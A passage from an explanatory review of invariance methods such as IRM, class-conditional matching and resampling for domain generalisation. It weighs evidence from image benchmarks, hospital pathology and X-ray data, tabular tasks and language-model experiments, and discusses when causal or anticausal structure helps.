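| Best accuracy on training environments left out in turn | 62.9% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
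| Best accuracy on data from the test environment | 65.3% | 63.2% | 64.3% |

The matching method is Li and colleagues' version, which uses a discriminator for each class. Under the first rule, most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other four collections, IRM scored within 1.3 points of ERM. Across all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule.

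ERM also did better than the best results previously published for other methods. On PACS, for instance, it reached 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation explain this. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also concludes from DomainBed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent test protocols.

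Augmentation is also a way of imposing invariance. During training on photographs, the software randomly cropped and flipped the images, shifted their colours and turned a tenth of them grey. This makes colour a less reliable cue, whichever method is used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. They switched it off for the digits, where knowing which features to remove would have solved the problem the methods were being tested on. On the photographs, ERM therefore combines ordinary training with some human knowledge about which features are unstable.

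On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the methods' settings. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when they used data from the test environment, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they used data set aside from the training environments. These figures average three tests, each with a different environment held out, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The set-aside data contain the same misleading colours as the training data, so using them to choose settings favours those that exploit colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

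The tie on photographs is roughly what theory predicts. Ahuja and colleagues point out that images labelled by people may contain no effects of the label. If so, the shift between environments is a covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly observe that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a giraffe has the same label in a photograph and a cartoon. The result is good evidence that IRM brings little benefit on annotated photographs, but it provides almost no evidence about anticausal tasks.

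### When using an unstable feature does no harm

A benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring an unstable feature only if using that feature lowers test accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks don't meet this requirement.

The first of the two eye clinics shows how easily this can happen. The best rule there adds vessel damage, which is stable, to twice the brightness, which isn't, and it is 87% accurate. Suppose that in a new clinic brightness has means of $b$ in ill patients and $-b$ in healthy ones, instead of 1 and −1. The accuracy of the same rule is then

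$$F\!\left(\frac{0.5+2b}{\sqrt5}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vessel damage alone gives 69% everywhere. The rule that uses brightness stays ahead until $b$ falls below 0.31. If the link between brightness and disease were half as strong in the new clinic as in the old one, the rule would still be 75% accurate, and a benchmark built from these clinics would reward the model for relying on an unstable feature.

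*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, in general, a test environment can expose a model's reliance on an unstable correlation only if that correlation reverses there or at least becomes much weaker relative to the noise. When this condition holds, models that do better on familiar data shouldn't reliably do better on new data, but in practice they usually do. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documented this pattern and named it "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the pattern disappears when a shift can expose such reliance, then show that most leading datasets still display it. Their audit covered image datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS benchmark suites, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

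In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues dispute that harmful reversals are rare outside the laboratory, which is another possible reading of the same facts. They searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of images on which models that score better by the usual measure did worse. They found such groups, sometimes containing over half the test set, and the images within a group had recognisable content in common. A good average can therefore hide serious failures. But they selected the groups for this pattern, so we can't infer from them how often a whole new hospital would resemble one.

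Large pretrained models have made the photograph benchmarks even less informative, because sketches, for example, are hardly a new environment for a network that has seen millions of them. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on these benchmarks without further training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar or identical images, and also finds that the environments within each benchmark are not very distinct. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argued that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights.

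Recent comparisons have not changed the ranking much. Behnam and Wang (2026) found that, with a fixed pretrained network, IRM was within half a point of ERM on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. CIRCE, a class-conditional method, trailed ERM by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Only their own method had a clear lead, and it had the tuning advantage described earlier. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason the success on coloured digits hasn't carried over. Colour is a simple signal whose link to the label shifts strongly, which suits methods that compare averages or groups. The differences between photograph collections are subtle and involve many features at once.

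### Tissue from a new hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts of this kind. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small images of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of each image contains tumour. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports 302,436 training images from three hospitals, 34,904 images from a fourth for choosing settings, and 85,054 test images from a fifth.

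ERM was 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3% at the fifth hospital. The alternatives did no better there. IRM reached 64.2%, and a method that minimises the error at the worst training hospital reached 68.4%. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across hospitals regardless of class, reached 59.5%.

A lead of a few points on Camelyon17 means little by itself, because results vary a lot by chance. Repeated runs of the same method had standard deviations of six to eight points, about as large as the gap between ERM and IRM. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten runs didn't remove the spread, although strong data augmentation reduced it.

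Jiang and Veitch tested ACTIR, their method for anticausal shifts, on this dataset and two image collections, PACS and VLCS. The results below for PACS and VLCS are averages over the four possible test environments.

| Dataset | Label frequencies across environments | ERM | IRM | ACTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Equal | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| PACS | Equal, after resampling | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
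| VLCS | Unequal | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.5% |

ACTIR's lead on Camelyon17 is encouraging and probably more than noise in this set-up, given five runs per method and standard errors of about two points for ERM and ACTIR. ACTIR also improved faster than the other methods when Jiang and Veitch retrained its last layer on a few labelled images from the new hospital. On the photographs, its average lead over ERM was under one point. It did worse than ERM on sketches, which Jiang and Veitch attribute to training environments that were all in colour.

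ACTIR's results are weak evidence that the anticausal structure suits these problems, although they have been taken as a sign that it does. ACTIR's penalty could help for reasons unrelated to causal direction. Annotators also labelled the photographs, so the images may have caused the labels, whereas an anticausal structure requires the labels to cause the images.

ACIA has the highest Camelyon17 score among these studies, at 84.4% (Behnam and Wang also give it as 87% in their text). But all ten earlier methods in Behnam and Wang's comparison scored below the 70.3% that Koh and colleagues reported for ERM.

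It is not entirely clear why ERM did poorly at the fifth hospital. In Camelyon17, tumours are equally common at every hospital, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a model predict the label. *Accuracy on the Line* attributes the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that artefacts of staining or sample collection can also act as misleading cues, but this can happen only if the artefacts are associated with tumours within the training hospitals. If the new stain is just unfamiliar, the training hospitals' data may contain no unstable correlation for an invariance penalty to remove.

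RxRx1, another dataset in WILDS, is a much clearer example of an anticausal task, although it has had less attention in this debate. Experimenters disrupt a gene in some cells and photograph them, and the model must predict the disrupted gene from the photograph. Editing the photograph could not change which gene was disrupted. Each experimental batch repeats the same design, so the classes are about equally common in every batch. IRM ought to be able to work under these conditions.

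ERM identified the gene in 29.9% of images from new batches, CORAL in 28.4% and IRM in 8.2%, with standard deviations of about one point or less. I don't think this refutes the theory, because IRM probably failed in training. The task has more than a thousand classes, and IRM also scored only half as high as ERM on a dataset of wildlife photographs with many species. Still, this is the most direct real-data test of IRM on a fully anticausal task in these benchmarks.

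### Which diagnoses are anticausal?

Many well-known medical datasets are not anticausal by Castro and colleagues' editing test. The labels in Camelyon17, for example, are annotations, because pathologists outlined the tumours by looking at the slides. Behnam and Wang nonetheless treat the dataset as anticausal. The disagreement matters little in practice where the tissue is unambiguous, for the same reason as with clearly written digits.

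Large collections of chest X-rays are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. Their labels are usually findings that software extracts from radiologists' reports. Editing an X-ray could change the report, so the label is partly an annotation of the image. But radiologists can also use blood tests when writing their reports, as Castro and colleagues noted.

Predicting a laboratory result from a medical image is a clear anticausal task. Editing a chest X-ray can't change the result of a COVID-19 swab, and the infection that the swab detects alters the lungs. Predicting a diagnosis that doctors confirm months later is also anticausal if the disease was already present when they took the image.

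A later outcome such as death can't have caused a patient's earlier measurements. The test still seems to make the task anticausal, because editing the patient's record wouldn't prevent the death. Low blood pressure on Monday and death on Friday are both effects of how ill the patient was, and treatment in between may have changed the outcome. No fixed mechanism leads from the label to the input here, so there is no general reason to expect P(input given label) to stay the same.

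Even when a diagnosis task is clearly anticausal, its data can shift in several ways. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging*, distinguish shifts in prevalence, in how a disease presents and in how people annotate it. Class-conditional matching is suited to shifts in prevalence. If the disease looks different at two hospitals, matching can discard good features, as it did with the early and late tumours at hospitals C and D. If the hospitals use different labelling standards, the matched classes don't mean the same thing.

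Chest tubes are an example of an unstable effect. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so the tube is an effect of the disease by way of the doctor's decision. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from these tubes. The tubes predict the condition very well in a collection that includes many treated patients, but they are useless for detecting it in a newly arrived patient who has no tube, for whom an automatic diagnosis would matter most.

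### Models that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how differences in prevalence can create a misleading cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, they used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

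A network could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time, and knowing the hospital is nearly enough to score well on the pooled data. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.86. The network they trained to detect pneumonia reached 0.93 on the pooled data but 0.82 in Indiana.

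A controlled version of the experiment used images selected so that pneumonia was either equally common at the two training sources or ten times as common at one of them. With equal prevalence, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training sources. With the tenfold difference, it did better on the training sources and worse in Indiana. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is in the test data, so a simple mismatch in prevalence can't explain the drop, which occurred because the model had learned to use features that identified the hospital.

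Guo and colleagues built this situation with three colours, where features that reveal the environment also reveal which label is more common there. In the hospital data, equal prevalence removed the incentive to use such features, without any invariance penalty. Balancing the classes within each hospital before training is therefore a sensible first step for anyone pooling medical data, provided they correct the model's probabilities for local prevalence afterwards. Balancing doesn't help with cues such as chest tubes, which are associated with the disease within each hospital.

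Ahuja and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which DeGrave and others found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on cues such as the source of the data instead of changes in the lungs. In some training sets, the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly.

Invariance can't fix a dataset in which each label occurs in only one source. Class-conditional matching compares patients with the same label across sources, and here there are none to compare. IRM's condition doesn't rule out a model that uses the source either, because no value of that feature occurs in both environments. The only remedies are to collect both classes from the same source or to use outside knowledge about which features to ignore.

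### Choosing a model before the new hospital has labels

These failures make it risky to choose a model by its accuracy at the training hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the training condition that scored higher at familiar hospitals scored lower in Indiana. Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022) found a similar inverse relation on Camelyon17, where some models did better at the new hospital as they did worse at the old ones. They suggest that earlier studies missed such cases because those studies examined a biased selection of models.

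Koh and colleagues chose settings using data from an environment left out of training, such as one hospital. On their datasets, this led to test scores as good as or better than those from choosing settings on data from the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on DomainBed. Koh and colleagues think the difference may arise because their datasets tend to have many environments, while DomainBed's have a few that differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs, so settings chosen on one are poorly suited to another.

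Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so its single validation hospital may not resemble the test hospital. A developer with three or four sites faces the same problem. According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and Koyejo also recommend against relying on averages over several datasets, since these can hide the one dataset in which a misleading correlation matters. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change old correlations.

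### Invariance methods on X-rays and hospital records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) made the broadest clinical comparison, in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They tested eight methods designed to work in new environments on chest X-rays and intensive-care records from multiple sites. Neither task is cleanly anticausal by the distinctions above, because the X-ray labels came mostly from radiologists' reports and the records were used to predict death in hospital.

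None of the methods consistently and significantly outperformed ERM on the X-rays. Zhang and colleagues also altered the data to create plausible shifts, such as biased sampling of patients. In some of these scenarios, the methods brought limited gains on the intensive-care records. This fits the criticism of the photograph benchmarks, since the gains appeared only where the researchers had ensured a relevant change.

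A developer who knows which cue is misleading can do more. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, assume that the training data record the cue, Z, for every image. They first weight each example by

$$u(y,z)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,\,Z=z)},$$

which makes the label and the cue unrelated in the weighted data. They then penalise differences between the features of examples with different values of Z.

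The weights solve the problem in the earlier lighting example. Without them, a penalty of this kind would count against a good model that ignores the light, because the light is on more often for ill patients. The weights are 0.625 for the common combinations of illness and lighting and 2.5 for the rare ones. After weighting, half the patients in each kind of light are ill and the model flags 50% of both groups, so it incurs no penalty.

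Makar and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that this approach can give more robust predictors and need less data than standard regularisation. In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) then applied the idea to detecting pneumonia in X-rays when its prevalence differed between men and women. They wanted predictions to be independent of sex among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, which is Veitch and colleagues' signature for anticausal tasks. Methods designed for robustness often met this condition better than methods that imposed it directly.

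The clinical evidence is thus more favourable when someone specifies the unstable feature than when the algorithm has to find it by comparing hospitals. This is unsurprising, because most datasets cover few hospitals and many features might differ between them. Relying on someone to specify the feature also limits the benefit, because a developer who doesn't know about the chest tubes won't have recorded them.

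### Should a model discard the effects of the label?

Patient records and surveys have named columns, which allows a more direct test in which a researcher decides which columns are causes of the label and trains a model on those alone. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments.

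In every task, the model that used all the columns was more accurate than the model that used only causes, in both familiar and new environments. The causal model also lost at least as much accuracy when it moved to a new environment. Methods designed to learn causal or invariant predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal columns. Nastl and Hardt had to judge which columns were causal, but their conclusion did not change when they allowed for misclassified columns.

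This is strong evidence against predicting from the causes alone, which the original theory of IRM seems to encourage, but it is consistent with the mathematics. In the three-variable example, ignoring the symptom helped only after a very large change in its noise, and the 16 datasets don't seem to contain shifts that large. The theory is also about the worst environment in which a model might be used, and testing on the environments in a dataset can't rule out a worse one.

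Nastl and Hardt's study provides limited evidence about anticausal prediction. A fully anticausal task has no causal columns to keep, so methods meant for such tasks keep the stable effects of the label and remove only the unstable ones. The study's main comparison doesn't separate these two groups. Its results do suggest that symptoms usually remain informative at other hospitals. A developer therefore needs a specific reason to remove one, such as knowing that a chest tube appears only after treatment.

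## Text and self-supervised learning: predicting parts of the input from other parts

The words of a sentence are harder to sort into causes and effects of the label than the columns of a patient record. In self-supervised learning, the label is part of the input, such as a masked word or a patch of an image. Arjovsky and colleagues counted this among the problems that might be anticausal. In their account, hidden factors produce observations, which people then label. Predicting those labels from the observations follows the causal direction. A self-supervised model that recovers the hidden factors has to infer causes from their effects, and the conditional distributions it learns may vary with the source of the data.

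A hidden word can be a cause or an effect of the words around it. In the sentence "The patient had a fever, so the doctor ordered a blood test," the words before "test" helped to cause it, while the words after "fever" are partly its effects. Most words in the middle of a text are both effects of earlier words and causes of later ones, so predicting masked words is partly causal and partly anticausal. Words also share causes, such as the topic, the author and the type of publication.

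These shared causes change the conditional distribution. If the hidden word is either "cold" or "malaria", a note that mentions fever is more likely to be about malaria in a clinic where malaria is common. This is label shift, with the hidden word as the label.

A language model should not necessarily ignore the difference. A long passage usually reveals where it came from, and if a model recognises notes as coming from that clinic, it ought to predict "malaria" more often. Invariance is more attractive for correlations we don't want the model to use, such as one between "doctor" and "he".

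### One prediction head per source

The most direct test of the idea in language modelling comes from Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*. They started with distilBERT and RoBERTa, two small existing models that predict masked words. Each has a main body, which computes the features Φ, and a head, which turns the features into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Peyrard and colleagues gave the model one head $w_e$ for each of $n$ environments and averaged the heads' scores:

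$$\hat y=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}w_e(\Phi(x))\Big).$$

Training cycles through the environments, taking one batch of text from each. Each batch updates the body and its environment's own head, using the ordinary loss on the averaged prediction with no penalty term.

The scheme adapts a game from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020). The game is in equilibrium when no environment can lower its own error by changing its own head. Since any one head can move the average, the average is then optimal in every environment, which is IRM's condition. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria and the invariant predictors are the same set. But Peyrard and colleagues' models may not have reached an equilibrium, since in one experiment the heads were still drifting apart as training went on.

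They compared their method with ordinary training and two controls. The multi-task control gives each environment a separate head and doesn't average them. The ensemble control averages the heads but updates all of them on every batch. Most of the scores below are perplexities, which fall as a model gives the correct word higher probability, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Ensemble control | Invariant training |
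|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on clean text after training on clean text and raw HTML | distilBERT | 4.71 | 4.66 | 4.43 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.93 | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| Gender bias | distilBERT | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.317 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| Perplexity on familiar sources | distilBERT | 26.0 | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| Perplexity on new sources | distilBERT | 31.5 | 32.8 | 30.3 |

In the HTML experiment, one environment was clean Wikipedia articles and the other was Wikipedia pages with all their HTML code. Invariant training lowered perplexity by 6% to 7% compared with ordinary training. But the test text was also clean Wikipedia, so the experiment didn't involve a new source.

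For the gender test, one environment was unaltered Wikipedia text, and the other was text in which Peyrard and colleagues had swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The bias score is 0 if the model gives both words of a pair equal probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one of them. The table shows the results when the swapped environment was a quarter the size of the unaltered one. When the two environments were the same size, ordinary training did about as well as invariant training. Peyrard and colleagues conclude that their method makes careful balancing unnecessary.

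I think the method is a form of balancing, because training alternates between the environments and the smaller one therefore supplies half the batches. The ensemble control also alternates, and it achieved about four-fifths of the method's improvement with distilBERT and nearly all of it with RoBERTa. The multi-task control alternates too but improved little, perhaps because its heads predict separately. Much of the bias also remained. A score of 0.31 corresponds to giving one word about 82% and the other 18%.

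The last test used the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with 11 of its sources as training environments. Perplexity fell by 22% on the training sources but only 4% on new ones. Invariance should produce the opposite pattern, since an invariant predictor leaves out information that is useful in training. Something else, such as giving each source equal turns in training, probably explains much of the gain. But the ensemble control did worse than ordinary training on new sources, so updating the heads separately may have helped there. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average score rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

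Peyrard and colleagues also trained a multilingual model with English and Farsi as the two environments, and its perplexity fell from 14.6 to 6.4. They suggest that the model may have learned to recognise the two languages and treat them separately. If so, it improved by a method that Guo and colleagues had identified for getting around IRM's constraint.

### Later work on language models

There is still little research on invariance in pretraining. Recent papers mostly apply the idea to later stages of training or to related problems. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) observes that earlier invariance methods mainly targeted classification of images or tables, and that nobody had adapted them to generating text with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It builds its own environments by grouping problems with the same logical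 structure, because reasoning datasets don't come divided this way. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses IRM to edit models that handle both text and images. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses IRM to interpret why fine-tuning on incorrect reasoning helps, treating each type of error as an environment. Explaining a result this way is weaker evidence than testing IRM as a training method.

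*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) addresses the case with no labels. It divides the hidden variables into those that depend on the environment and those that don't. Without labels, P(Φ) is the only one of the theory's three distributions that we can compare across environments. Requiring P(Φ) to be the same across environments would exclude even the stable sign in hospitals A and B.

A language model becomes more likely to state a falsehood, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", if its pretraining text repeats it often enough. To address this, *Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests treating information channels as environments and learning what is invariant across them. This could work against a falsehood confined to a few channels, but not against a popular myth that appears in all of them, because the myth would also be invariant.

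### Which came first, the text or the label?

When text has labels, the causal direction between text and label depends on how the data were collected. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) sorted common language tasks by treating one variable as the cause if it existed first and someone produced the other from it. Summarising and parsing are causal tasks, because a person reads the text and then writes the summary or marks the grammar. Inferring the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the writer's opinion shaped the text.

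For some tasks, the causal direction depends on how the data were collected. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators chose a piece of text and then wrote a question that it answered, so predicting the answer is anticausal. Natural Questions starts from search queries, so predicting the answer is causal. Researchers often merge such datasets, and no single invariance condition suits the combined data.

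Jin and colleagues first checked whether the principle of independent mechanisms holds for text. If it does, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than the reverse. They estimated both lengths for six sets of translations in which they knew the original language. Describing the original first took fewer bits in five of the six, by up to 14%. But for English and French, the description was shorter with English first whichever language was the original, so the direction of translation determined which order was shorter in only two of the three language pairs.

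They then surveyed published results:

| Technique | Average gain, causal tasks | Average gain, anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unlabelled inputs | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Adapting a model with some labelled data from the new domain | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

The result for unlabelled inputs agrees with Schölkopf and colleagues' earlier finding on numerical data. This evidence is modest, because the two groups contain different tasks, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selective publication may have affected the averages. They also ran a simulation with a simple cipher, in which unlabelled data raised a translation score by 38 points in the anticausal direction and by 2 to 4 points in the causal one. However, the unlabelled data trained the model to remove noise, which only the anticausal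 task required.

The adaptation result is harder to interpret, because a large gain from adaptation can mean that the original model did badly in the new domain. Jin and colleagues expected adaptation to work better in causal tasks because P(label given input) should be stable there. But if that relationship were stable and the model had learned it well, there would be little to gain. The survey therefore doesn't show that causal tasks are more robust, and doesn't test invariant predictors.

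### Penalties that match the causal structure

Veitch and colleagues tested them by building a causal and an anticausal task from the same kind of text. They fine-tuned BERT, another masked-word model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The nuisance Z was whether the review's star rating was high or low, a proxy for its sentiment.

| | Causal version | Anticausal version |
|---|---|---|
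| Label | Whether readers found the review helpful | Whether the product has a "Clothing" tag |
| Reason for the direction | Readers vote after reading the text | The type of product affects what the reviewer writes |
| How the researchers linked the label to the rating | A different threshold of votes for high and low ratings | Keeping a selected subset of reviews |
| Matching penalty | Predictions unrelated to the rating overall | Predictions unrelated to the rating within each class |

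In training, the label agreed with the rating 30% of the time. As agreement rose in the test sets, the accuracy of models with no penalty fell sharply, and in the causal version it was below chance at 80% agreement. In both versions, accuracy fell less for models with the matching penalty, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training data.

Veitch and colleagues also swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews to see whether the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the data's causal structure reduced these changes, but in the anticausal version the overall penalty increased them. In a separate anticausal test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a misleading signal about the review's score. Reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the class-conditional penalty, compared with at least 2.8% with the overall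 penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also made the model much less accurate.

These experiments are good evidence that the penalty should match the causal structure. They are weaker evidence about how often the penalty would help in practice, because Veitch and colleagues recorded the nuisance, kept the classes balanced and changed only the link between the nuisance and the label. The causal version is also rather artificial, since the different thresholds make the label depend on the star rating.

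The last test used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose label states whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, which makes the task anticausal. They often used words like "not" when writing contradictions, so a model can guess the label from such words. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but the overall penalty did not improve it.

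Sentence pairs suit IRM better than most real data, because the label precedes the text and the classes are about equally common. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on this kind of task in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. On toy data with one-letter sentences, ERM scored 0% when the misleading cue reversed, and IRM scored 100%. They then added an artificial marker to real sentence pairs. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the hardest test. On that test, ERM scored 79.2%, IRM 83.5% and a model trained without markers 88.9%. IRM closed 44% of the gap between ERM and that model, compared with 89% on Colored MNIST.

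This is partly because ERM relied less on the cue to begin with, since the sentences predict the label better than the marker does. IRMv1 may also have been at a disadvantage, because the sentences alone gave an error of about 11%, and in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit task IRMv1's extra solutions appear when the stable feature's error is below about 15%. With natural cues, such as negation or words shared by the two sentences, IRM's advantage was again small and varied between runs. It tended to beat ERM only when the cue was strong and common and the training set was large. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) extends this work to several kinds of shortcut, again creating the environments by varying the shortcuts' strength.

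### When a text's source predicts its label

A hospital's abbreviations can reveal where a clinical note came from, which can lead to the problem Zech and colleagues found in X-rays. Tan, Sheng and colleagues released software for studying provenance shift, their term for changes in the link between a text's source and its label (*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, May 2026).

They fine-tuned BERT with 18 training methods on six datasets. In three, the texts came from different sources, such as two medical institutions. In the other three, an attribute such as the patient's sex or the text's genre served as the source. During training, the label was positive in about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other, and in the main test they swapped these percentages. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, which here appears to mean the source on which the model did worse.

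| Method | Average, three datasets with different sources | Average, three datasets with attributes | MultiNLI, by genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| IRM | 59% | 42% | 40% |
| Matching features overall | 58% | 40% | 35% |
| Class-conditional matching | 56% | 38% | 33% |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 65% | 62% | 63% |

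Both resampling methods in the last two rows make the label unrelated to the source before training. Discarding examples did best on average, even though it leaves only about 40% of the data at these proportions. Most of the more elaborate methods barely improved on ERM, and the main exceptions also used some form of balanced sampling.

Theory predicts some of these failures. When prevalence is 20% in one source and 80% in the other, useful stable features in an anticausal task can't meet the conditions that IRM and overall matching impose. The failure of class-conditional matching is a bigger problem for the theory, because Tan and colleagues derive that condition as the right objective. The version they tested trains a discriminator against the model, which can be hard to do well. They also chose settings on validation data with the same misleading link as the training data. Veitch and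 colleagues instead reported results for many penalty strengths, which shows that good settings exist but not that a developer could find them. The toolkit's comparison doesn't include their class-conditional penalty.

Tan and colleagues found that the amount the link between source and label had changed predicted accuracy after the shift better than accuracy on familiar data did. As the link changed more, worst-group accuracy fell in nearly a straight line. This is partly arithmetic, since a model's accuracy on one source is the average of its accuracy on the two labels, weighted by how common each label is in that source. A developer could still use the line to estimate how much change a model can tolerate.

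Tan and colleagues tested only one direction of shift, with two sources and two labels at a time. Resampling gets harder with many sources, because some combinations of source and label may have hardly any examples. It also didn't solve every problem they tried. When the task was to predict deaths in hospital from clinical notes, the best methods were right only 47% of the time in the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.
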